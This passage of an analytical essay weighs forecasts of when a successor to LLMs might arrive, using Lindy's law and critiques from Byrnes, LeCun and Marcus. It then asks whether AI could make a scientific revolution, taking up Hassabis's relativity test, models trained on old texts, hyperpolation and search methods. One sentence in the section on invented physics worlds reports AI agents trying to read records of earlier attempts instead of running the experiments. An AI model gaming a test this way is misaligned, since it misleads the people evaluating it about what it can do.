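| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | Several layers of artificial neurons | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | Practical training of networks with many layers | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer and LLM, 2017 | Attention, and training on huge amounts of text | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
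| Chatbots, 2022 | Training on human feedback | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | Long reasoning before the answer | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Alexander himself gives figures only for the transformer and deep learning, and only for the 25% and 50% chances. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. That would make the transformer the most likely of the three to be a wrong turn.

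### Where the waiting times come from

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. He explains the idea with geysers in an earlier post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour. If the visitor knows instead that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

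To turn this into numbers, suppose we come across an era at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An era that has lasted *t* years and will last exactly *s* more has used up a share *t*/(*t* + *s*). It will last longer than that only if it has used up a smaller share, so

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

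For the second geyser, the chance of waiting at least another hour is 10/70, so the chance of an eruption within that hour is 86%. The chance of waiting at least *s* longer is a half when *s* = *t*, so the median wait equals the time already passed. It is three quarters when *s* = *t*/3 and one quarter when *s* = 3*t*. These are the quartiles in the table.

The rule gives a one in four chance that a successor to the transformer will arrive by 2029 and the same chance that none will arrive before 2053, so the later date matters as much as the earlier one.

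### Whether the rule deserves trust

The physicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993 and applied it to everything from the Berlin Wall to the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the usual derivation, the one above, breaks down once we know how old the thing is. At that point we should use what we know about how long such things last. If Π(*x*) is the share of them that last at least *x* years, the chance of *s* more years is

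$$\frac{\Pi(t+s)}{\Pi(t)}$$

For example, Gott's formula gives a 70-year-old an even chance of reaching 140, while mortality tables give her none. The estimates are closer in Caves's baseball example. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating them as one of 30 equally good clubs gives 26%. They won in 2005, but one season is little evidence for either estimate.

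Caves concludes that the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale. AI paradigms come closer to fitting that description than people or baseball teams do, since we have seen so few of them. But we do know how many researchers are looking for a new one, how much money they have, and roughly what they have tried.

If we assume the search has a constant yearly chance of success, the long tail shrinks. A chance of about 7.4% a year also gives a median wait of nine years, but the quartiles are 3.7 and 18 years instead of 3 and 27. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves notes that Gott also derived his rule by assuming exponential decay, the pattern that a constant chance produces. The long tail appears when we don't know the yearly chance, because every year without success suggests that it is low.

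Even the meaning of Lindy's law is unsettled. Alexander sometimes says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted, but under his formula the average wait is infinite, because a few extremely long waits dominate it. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law by the average instead. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of *s* more years is the square of Alexander's, and the forecast is much earlier:

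| Assumption about a successor to the transformer | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait equals present age (Alexander) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Constant yearly chance, same median | 3.7 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| Average wait equals present age | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 9 years |

The lower quartile is under four years in all three rows, so Alexander's main point, that a new paradigm could come soon, doesn't depend on the exact formula. It depends much more on the choice of landmark. The lower quartile is 20 years if AGI needs an advance as large as the multi-layer perceptron, but eight months if it needs only another step like chain of thought. The landmarks' dates are debatable too. Many people date modern deep learning from 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

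A forecast from one interval also depends heavily on the date it is made. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule gave a 75% chance of an equally important advance by 2021 and an 89% chance by 2026. None has come, at least by Alexander's list. In 2009, just before modern deep learning took off, it gave only a 2% chance that an advance as large as the multi-layer perceptron would come within a year. These two surprises in opposite directions show that a single forecast from the rule provides little information, though they don't refute the rule, which is meant to be right only on average.

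Alexander considers the objection that the next discovery would take longer because the easy ones come first. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they age, which has tended to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has grown unusually fast and that AI systems will soon help with the research, so he treats his waiting times as an upper bound. But most AI researchers work on improving LLMs. If companies have neglected the alternatives because LLMs pay so well, the number of people searching for a replacement may have grown much less than the field.

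### From a new paradigm to general AI

Alexander observes that the 25% chance falls three to five years from now, which is about when people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will happen. He is comparing the early end of one forecast with what sounds like the middle of another. His median dates, 2035 and 2042, are for a discovery rather than for AGI.

An advance as important as the transformer might also fail to supply whatever LLMs lack. Suppose AGI needs two such advances, one after the other, and each has the constant 7.4% yearly chance. The median wait then rises from nine years to about 22, and the lower quartile from 3.7 to 12.5. Sceptics who believe that LLMs lack several separate abilities therefore have a better reason to expect long timelines than those who think they lack only one.

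An invention also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers they need. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

Research on past progress partly supports him. Better algorithms are thought to have made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of ten, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary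 by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, attributes most of the gain to innovations whose benefits grow with computing power.

Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. In a training run a million times larger, it would be 2 × 2⁶, or 128, times as efficient. A company with large data centres could get that gain at once, as Alexander expects. But a method that looked no better than the old one on a university's budget might also have a large advantage at scale, which nobody could discover without an expensive training run that might fail. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such methods are weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past, as Lindy's law does.

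Existing computers may not suit a new paradigm. Engineers have designed chips, software and data centres around the arithmetic that deep learning needs. A new paradigm that is still a form of deep learning, which Alexander thinks likely, could probably use them, but one that worked very differently might have to wait for new hardware.

### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Alexander names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus as the sceptics who usually argue that AI research went wrong when it turned to LLMs. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs. He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and use that knowledge to plan. Text leaves out much of what a child learns by watching objects fall and roll.

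Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. He has long argued for symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and facts, because neural networks tend to be unreliable in situations unlike their training. He, Quattrociocchi and Capraro made a similar complaint in their reply to Chen and colleagues.

Part of what Marcus wants, neural networks working with symbolic programs, may already exist. Claude can write a proof and Lean can check it, and the combination has produced results that neither could have produced alone. Either this is a new paradigm that has already arrived, or it is an LLM using a tool, in which case the LLM paradigm is broader than its critics suggest. The kind of learning LeCun wants would matter a great deal for robots, but it is less obvious why a philosopher of mathematics would need it.

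### Byrnes on continual learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of AI modelled on the brain, has a more specific objection, which concerns continual learning, a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most chatbots lack this ability. Developers fix a model's weights before release and conversations don't change them, so the model starts each conversation with no memory of what the user taught it in the last one.

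In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that saving notes for an LLM to reread preserves information without building knowledge. He says no system of notes could substitute for the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert. He asks the reader to imagine sealing human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years. By the end, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He is confident that LLMs with fixed weights couldn't do the same.

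In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers remove from a model's training data everything that mentions or depends on linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. They then train the model and give it several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

The reason lies in how LLMs produce text. For each word fragment, or token, the model passes everything in its context window (the text it can currently take into account) through a fixed sequence of layers, each of which can build only on the ones before it. Ideas also build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the chain of new ideas is longer than the sequence of layers allows, the model can't reach the last idea. Its weights don't change between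 tokens, so it has to process the books from scratch for each one. A human student doesn't have to start over, because studying the early chapters has changed her brain.

A commenter called Alex points out that reasoning models escape the limit on layers by writing each conclusion down as text, which the early layers can read on the next pass. A good enough explanation of a matrix might let the model grasp the idea quickly and move on to the next one, and training could reward explanations that work. Byrnes answers that the model's notes only make the textbook longer. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

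The dispute therefore depends on how far good notes can compress a new idea. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and it would be hard to do well because so much modern science and engineering depends on the subject. Training a model only on older writing would avoid that problem, but there is probably too little older writing to train a strong model.

Results from autumn 2026 offer some indirect evidence. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights, and it did much better when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. Such notes evidently help with new material, although the rules of a small game are far shallower than linear algebra. Byrnes also cites mathematicians' apparent agreement that LLMs hadn't come up with useful new concepts. Proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released show that LLMs can sustain very long arguments.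 But Alpöge supplied the guiding idea for the Riemann proof, and few people understand the others well enough to say whether they contain new concepts.

Byrnes also argues that models won't pick up continual learning by imitation. Suppose a transformer watches another program learn an Atari game from scratch over a million rounds of practice. It may imitate the finished player well, but Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the learning itself, because the only practical way to find out what a million updates would do is to carry them out. Similarly, an LLM can imitate a person who has just spent a month studying a well-known branch of mathematics, since its training data contains the results of such study, but it can't imitate someone who spends years building a new field.

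That argument leaves open whether engineers could add continual learning to an LLM by other means. One commenter on Byrnes's post mentions work by the company Sakana in which a second network turns a document directly into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes replies that by real continual learning he means an open-ended ability to build new knowledge on old, which this isn't. He expects somebody to invent that sooner or later, as a learning algorithm in its own right. If it turns out to be an addition to LLMs, it might count as an evolution of the current method, which is how Genewein and colleagues classify models that keep learning after release.

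LLMs may also be able to produce their own successor without much ability to invent new concepts. Alex suggests that AI research has many easy improvements left that use only existing concepts. If so, a model that couldn't reinvent linear algebra could still automate much of that research, which might lead to a system that could reinvent it.

Byrnes's objection is more serious for the comparison with the best human thinkers than for office work. An accountant mostly applies concepts that others have written down, whereas a major philosopher often spends years developing a few new ones, each of which depends on the last. If Byrnes is right, chatbots could answer set questions better than any philosopher and still be unable to found a school of thought.

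### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes suspects that LLMs lack a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has a broadly similar structure throughout and seems to learn vision, language and mathematics in much the same way. The instructions for growing it have to fit in the human genome, which has only about 25,000 genes and also has to specify the rest of the body. Yet people with the same brain design as their ancestors on the savannah went on to develop farming, physics and computers.

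This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but it gives little indication of how hard the algorithm is to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and still disagree about what its layers do. The program that trains an LLM is also short compared with the model it produces, so the genome's small size doesn't by itself show that the brain has something LLMs lack. Human achievements also took thousands of years and billions of people, who passed down tools and books. Some of what looks like the power of a single brain may come from that accumulation.

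Byrnes answers that people accumulated all this without any outside teacher, which LLMs have not done. That is true so far, though nobody has given a large population of LLMs anything like the same time and freedom.

### Whether scaling has stalled

Alexander's last argument is that the search for a new paradigm will speed up when companies need one. He says new paradigms have typically taken over when extra computing power stopped improving the old one's results. While LLMs keep improving, companies have little reason to risk billions on something else. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out the proposals they already have, and then improvement to resume where it left off.

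Something like this may have happened in 2024. Many observers thought the gains from larger models were shrinking, and then developers introduced models trained to reason at length. That was a smaller change than the transformer, so it only modestly supports the idea that a larger change would come as quickly.

Alexander's own example of aircraft speed records suggests the opposite. Each generation of engine replaced the last until the record reached around 3,500 kilometres an hour, where it still stands because governments and companies weren't willing to pay for anything faster. AI companies have much stronger incentives to continue, but a long stall could scare off the investors who would have to fund the search for a new paradigm.

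By most published measures, LLMs hadn't stalled by autumn 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since GPT-5 than it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Predictions of a slowdown have also done badly. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and forecast that progress would level off, but the next model landed well above their curve. Alexander accepts that every such trend must flatten eventually. Counting from 2019, which many people consider the start of the scaling era, his rule gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least another seven.

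Some signs of trouble appear outside the benchmarks, such as the slow growth Naam found on OpenAI's real tasks. Imas and Garicano see extra spending behind Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that progress would slow if the money ran out. But the spending doesn't show a stall, since scaling means increasing inputs.

This exposes a weakness in Alexander's account of how companies switch to a new paradigm. They will notice a stall in whatever they measure and sell. If LLMs kept getting better at coding and mathematics but stopped improving at forming new concepts, revenue and most benchmark scores would keep rising, and nobody would have a strong commercial reason to look for a replacement for LLMs. AI might then remain below the best philosophers for a long time without anyone in the industry saying that LLMs had hit a limit.

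### How a new paradigm could speed progress up

Byrnes sees the need for a new paradigm as a cause for concern, though people who say AI needs one usually mean this to be reassuring. He guesses that the right algorithm would need about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading LLMs of 2022. He also expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less. He thinks superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, so he is less certain than many LLM enthusiasts that AGI will come soon, but he expects a much more abrupt change when it does.

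His estimate of the computing power comes from his theories about the brain and could be wrong by a large factor. The general point holds even with less extreme numbers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes quotes three estimates, which imply that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months. A new method that cut that requirement a thousandfold would equal about ten halvings, or five to seven years of ordinary progress. Companies could run it immediately in the data centres they had built for LLMs.

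Ordinary progress in LLMs also makes it harder for a new method to compete. If LLMs continued to improve at that pace, a rival that took nine years to mature would have to compete with LLMs roughly 11,000 to 260,000 times more efficient than today's. Companies would ignore the rival until it could do something LLMs couldn't. A new paradigm might therefore stay obscure for years and then overtake LLMs quickly, especially if it could keep learning.

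Alexander expects something in between, with the new paradigm starting where LLMs stop and improving at the same rate, so he thinks extrapolating from LLMs remains the best way to forecast AI even if they never reach AGI. Extrapolation is a reasonable default for abilities on which LLMs are already improving, but it can't predict when AI will gain an ability that LLMs may not have begun to acquire, because there is no trend to extend.

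## Whether AI could produce a scientific paradigm shift

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for the kind of originality that a scientific revolution requires. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein derived in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would consider a system that passed the test to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes him asking, in an earlier version of the idea, whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented the game.

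This test sets a far higher bar than most definitions of AGI, including the one that Genewein and colleagues at Hassabis's company use. A system that passed would be in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier. The test is better suited than those definitions to judging whether AI can match the very best thinkers, but it is hard to run and even harder to grade.

### Kuhn's account of revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", which *The Denario project* (2025) summarises as routine puzzle-solving within an accepted paradigm. The paradigm supplies the field's basic concepts, model solutions and standards for a good answer. When a result doesn't fit, scientists usually set the anomaly aside or adjust the theory. If serious anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis and its scientists begin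 to question the basic concepts. A revolution happens when most of the field adopts a rival paradigm, which brings its own standards.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the example of the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether and found none. Hendrik Lorentz reconciled this result with the ether by proposing that objects shorten as they move through it. In 1905 Einstein offered an alternative, special relativity, which didn't need an ether.

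Lorentz's mature theory and Einstein's made the same predictions for the experiments of the time, so no measurement could show which had started a revolution. The theories differed in which questions needed an answer, since only Lorentz's followers had to explain how the ether shortens a ruler. Kuhn also observed that a new paradigm often solves fewer puzzles than the old one at first, so its early supporters have to rely partly on faith. The committee that awarded Einstein the 1921 Nobel Prize cited his work on the photoelectric effect, not relativity.

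Even anomalies may look decisive only in hindsight. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity explains the difference. But few astronomers in 1911 saw the discrepancy as a crisis, partly because Hugo von Seeliger had attributed it in 1906 to dust near the Sun.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of today's AI for physics can't take part in this process. The best-known recent systems, such as Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, predict accurately without stating any laws. When such a system predicts wrongly, developers just retrain it, so its errors don't lead to a crisis as a theory's can. For example, a neural network trained on planetary positions would adjust its weights to fit Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, and nobody would learn that Newton's theory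 had a problem. The paper's table of discoveries has only a question mark in the space for new mathematical frameworks invented by AI. The criticism applies less to LLMs, which can write out a theory in words and equations.

### What the model may read

The cutoff date determines how much of Einstein's work is left for the model to do. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a cutoff of 1905, with special relativity as the target. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published both special relativity and the idea that led him to the general theory. He realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, so in a small enough region gravity and acceleration have the same effects. In 1911 he used this to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the amount he calculated in 1915. The mathematics of curved space that he needed was also in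 print by then, although he learned of it only in 1912, from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) starts from a 1952 letter in which Einstein sketched how discoveries happen. According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the basic principles of a theory, and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks LLMs can find patterns and are rapidly learning to prove things, but have no mechanism for the jump. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports his concession that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. Some of those assumptions were in print by 1911, so a model might pass Hassabis's test while skipping much of the jump. A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's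 claim better.

Asking the model for a better theory of gravity also gives too much away, because it identifies the problem to work on. In 1911 many leading physicists were more worried about radiation and quanta, the subject of that year's Solvay Conference, and part of Einstein's achievement was choosing to work on gravity anyway. A stricter version of the test would let the model choose a problem from the whole of physics.

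*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) would let the system request experiments, and people would report the results of any that were possible at the time. This is fairer than asking a model to theorise without a laboratory, but it creates another leak. Astronomers could already photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, and expeditions tried to measure the bending of light in 1912 and 1914, but rain stopped the first and war stopped the second. If the testers reported the result that a successful expedition would have obtained, the model would have evidence that Einstein lacked when he finished the theory.

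### Models trained only on old texts

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that telling a modern chatbot to forget the last hundred years didn't produce convincing results. Up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers, such as that the model was not familiar with something "as of 1914". The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914.

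Several larger models have followed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present TypewriterLM and compare it with others on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. These are the scores on the harder set of questions:

| Model | Text ends in | Weights (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 23.9% |
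| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 | 51.6% |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that barely beats guessing at school science won't find general relativity, and its failure would not be evidence of what stronger LLMs could do. *GPT-1905*, a sister model to GPT-1900, has a better cutoff for this purpose because its training text includes Lorentz's theory but stops just before special relativity. However, it is no larger than GPT-1900 and was trained on only about 40 billion tokens.

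The main difficulty is the shortage of text. TypewriterLM's collection contains 54 billion tokens and talkie's 260 billion. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) estimates that well over a trillion tokens from before 1931 could be collected, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement but still far less capable than the models that prove theorems today. Poor transcription is another problem. In the paper's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

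Levine and colleagues cite Hassabis's question but don't report testing talkie on it. They did give talkie examples of computer programs, which it could not have read about. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were that simple, but the result shows that a model can make some use of a concept from outside its period.

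Knowledge from after their cutoff dates gets into these models in surprising ways. Luo and colleagues filtered their sources by date, but some journals were dated by the year they first appeared, so later volumes were included, and TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, despite its 1930 cutoff. Levine and colleagues also found that modern transcription software tends to insert modern facts into transcriptions of old books. They used Claude as a judge when training talkie to hold a conversation, which introduced modern habits, such as an earlier version's tendency to respond in lists.

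Measured leakage of later text into TypewriterLM's training data is low. Under strict marking, the model correctly recalled only one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff. But it also recalled only 6.2% of earlier events, so it would have failed most questions about later ones even if a lot of later text had leaked in. A larger model trained on the same texts would recall more of what leaked, and a single page from the 1920s could invalidate a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

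Models can also have too little training data about the years just before the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. The probability it assigns to descriptions of historical events starts to fall gradually before 1840, partly because the court chronicles in its training data end in 1820 and officials compiled the next ones only in 1856. People write most of the history of a period after it is over. A model with a 1911 cutoff would similarly have little training data about the physics of 1907. If its texts were mostly English, like those of talkie and TypewriterLM, they might include none of Einstein's papers, which he wrote in German.

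### What would count as finding the theory

If a strong model trained only on text from before general relativity wrote down the theory's equations, graders would still need to check whether it had supplied the physical ideas behind them. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at essentially the same equations as Einstein in November 1915, after hearing him lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. Historians credit Einstein with the theory because he supplied the physical ideas. Graders who looked only for the equations would give both men equal credit.

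A model might instead propose a different theory that was good by the standards of the time. Gunnar Nordström published one in 1912 that reconciled gravity with special relativity without curved space. It predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly, but anyone who believed that Seeliger's dust explained the orbit could overlook that. Graders who know that later evidence favored general relativity would mark Nordström's theory wrong, though it was serious and original work.

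Repeated attempts make success easier to achieve and harder to interpret. If a model has a 1 in 500 chance of producing general relativity each time it runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 runs is

$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

The graders would then have about two correct theories among 1,000, and would recognize them because they had learned them at university. A physicist in 1911 couldn't have recognized them that way. To show that it had made the discovery, the model would have to choose the right theory itself and give reasons that would have been good in 1911.

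If a model trained only on texts from before relativity rediscovered the theory, that would demonstrate only one kind of scientific revolution. Einstein had few relevant observations and relied mainly on principles and mathematics, which LLMs are increasingly good at, whereas Darwin spent decades collecting facts about barnacles, pigeons and islands. A failure would be just as hard to generalise from, because the model might be too small or the texts too few. Tests on many discoveries, with different training cutoffs, would be far more informative than one on relativity.

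Some researchers invent new physics instead of using old texts. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the laws and make predictions from them. In one world, force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration, so an object stops as soon as the pushing stops. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in one that followed Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in one where four areas of physics were different. In the last world, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they fell back on real physics.

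This is close to the difficulty Kuhn described, in which scientists trained in an old paradigm keep applying its rules. But unlike Einstein, Zhang's models had learned the true laws of physics and had to reason as if those laws were false. The study included few runs, and newer models have come out since. Answers can leak from invented worlds too. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built worlds with hidden rules and found that AI agents sometimes tried to read the records of earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes a third approach. It presents real discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology, though a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it.

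### The obedient student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a 2025 essay that developers are training AI to be an excellent student, but that science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed." He wrote that students get good marks for predicting what the teacher wants, whereas Einstein and Copernicus revolutionized science by questioning what their teachers believed. Wolf had been a top student himself but found he was an unremarkable researcher.

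The way developers train models lends his argument some support. Suppose a company in 1900 had trained a model by the method DeepSeek-AI used, rewarding answers that matched a key. It would have rewarded the model for saying that two events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. Training on human preferences would have reinforced that answer, because physicists would have preferred it.

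Rewarding disagreement wouldn't be enough, though. Most people who reject accepted physics are wrong, and a model trained to contradict its textbooks would mainly produce bad theories. Einstein knew the accepted physics very well and gave up only the parts that conflicted with principles he thought more secure. The abilities Wolf wants to test, which include making general proposals from tiny hints, require good judgement as much as boldness. He suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they can't yet know about. Researchers could then use strong modern models, but recent discoveries on the scale of relativity are hard to find.

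### Hyperpolation

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord described more precisely what AI might lack. He calls it "hyperpolation", which means generalising into a dimension absent from the data.

A hiker walks along a straight path over a hill and records the height at every step. Her measurements fit the formula 10 − *x*², where *x* is the distance from the top of the path. Estimating the height between two of her steps is interpolation. Estimating it farther along the path than she walked is extrapolation. Estimating the height of the ground to the left of the path is hyperpolation, because the sideways distance, *y*, is zero in all her measurements.

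Many landscapes fit her data perfectly:

| Landscape | Formula | Height on the path at *x* = 1 | Height one step to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round hill | 10 − *x*² − *y*² | 9 | 8 |
| Long ridge | 10 − *x*² | 9 | 9 |
| Mountain pass | 10 − *x*² + *y*² | 9 | 10 |

More measurements on the path wouldn't help her choose. But if she had reason to think the hill looks the same from every side, she could reasonably guess the first formula, because it's the only one that would work. Symmetry or simplicity can therefore guide hyperpolation.

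Geometry offers a historical example of a paradigm shift. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Nineteenth-century mathematicians came to treat flat space as one case among many, the one with zero curvature, even though every survey until then had been consistent with flat space. Einstein later used curvature to explain gravity.

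Ord suggests that current AI systems lack fundamental creativity partly because they are poor at hyperpolation, which means generalizing into dimensions that the data doesn't cover. That is plausible for a system that learns to fit its data, since the fit doesn't reward good guesses about those dimensions. But it is hard to say which problems require hyperpolation, because this depends on how we describe the data. For example, Euclid would have needed hyperpolation to arrive at curved space, but a model trained on the work of nineteenth-century mathematicians would not, and Einstein could draw on that work too.

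The hiker's choice also resembles the convictions that guided some great scientists. Ian Leslie, discussing Zahavy's paper in August 2026, mentions Kepler's belief that the Sun is central, and adds Faraday's belief that a single creator made the forces of nature and Einstein's that the universe is a unified whole. We remember these convictions because they led to discoveries. Kepler was equally convinced, wrongly, that the distances between the planets follow from five regular solids nested inside one another.

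### Recombination and search

Almost no humans would pass Hassabis's test either. Thousands of trained physicists could read the same journals as Einstein, and Max Planck, one of the best of them, advised him not to work on gravity. Failing the test therefore can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. The test is still relevant to the claim that AI will surpass the best human thinkers, because Einstein was one of them and he passed it.

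Another reply is that revolutions often recombine existing ideas. *The Industrialization of Research* takes the opposing view, that special relativity required abandoning the concepts of 1905 rather than recombining them. The history supports both views. By 1905 Lorentz had published the equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and Henri Poincaré had questioned whether distant events can be absolutely simultaneous. Einstein derived Lorentz's equations from two principles and gave up universal time. Newton had explicitly stated the assumption of universal time in the *Principia*, and Ernst Mach had attacked it in 1883. A model could list a theory's stated assumptions and try dropping them, alone or in combination. Ten assumptions allow only 1,023 combinations, which is a small search for a computer. Assumptions that nobody has written down would be much harder to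 find.

Search can also produce ideas that weren't in the training data, if something checks them. In an interview that CMSWire published, Hassabis describes work that combines LLMs with evolutionary methods to discover new knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one such system. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each version, so the model doesn't have to identify the good ideas itself. The best versions become the starting point for the next round.

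The score is the weak point when the aim is a revolution. Suppose such a system had searched for a law of gravity in 1911, with a score for matching the orbit of Mercury. In Newton's law, the force weakens with the square of the distance. If the exponent is 2 + *δ* instead of 2, a nearly circular orbit turns by about π*δ* radians each time the planet goes round. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, and a radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so the missing 43 arcseconds require

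$$\delta \approx \frac{43}{415 \times \pi \times 206{,}265} \approx 0.00000016$$

The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this exponent, 2.00000016, in 1894. A search would find Hall's law long before it found curved space-time, because Hall changed only one number in Newton's law. Later work on the Moon's motion ruled Hall's law out, so a score that covered more observations would have rejected it. A score could also penalise adjustable numbers, and general relativity needs none to explain Mercury's orbit. In physics, a well-designed score might therefore lead a search in the right direction. But somebody has to design the score before the search starts, and Kuhn argued that scientific revolutions also change the standards for a good theory.

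So far, people have mostly chosen the problems that AI models work on in both physics and mathematics. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) describes a result in particle physics in which humans identified the problem and a model simplified and generalised the formula.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery for which its scientists said they had given Claude only general directions. They asked it to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, about 950 agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look, a job that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

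One AI agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the new system ART. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

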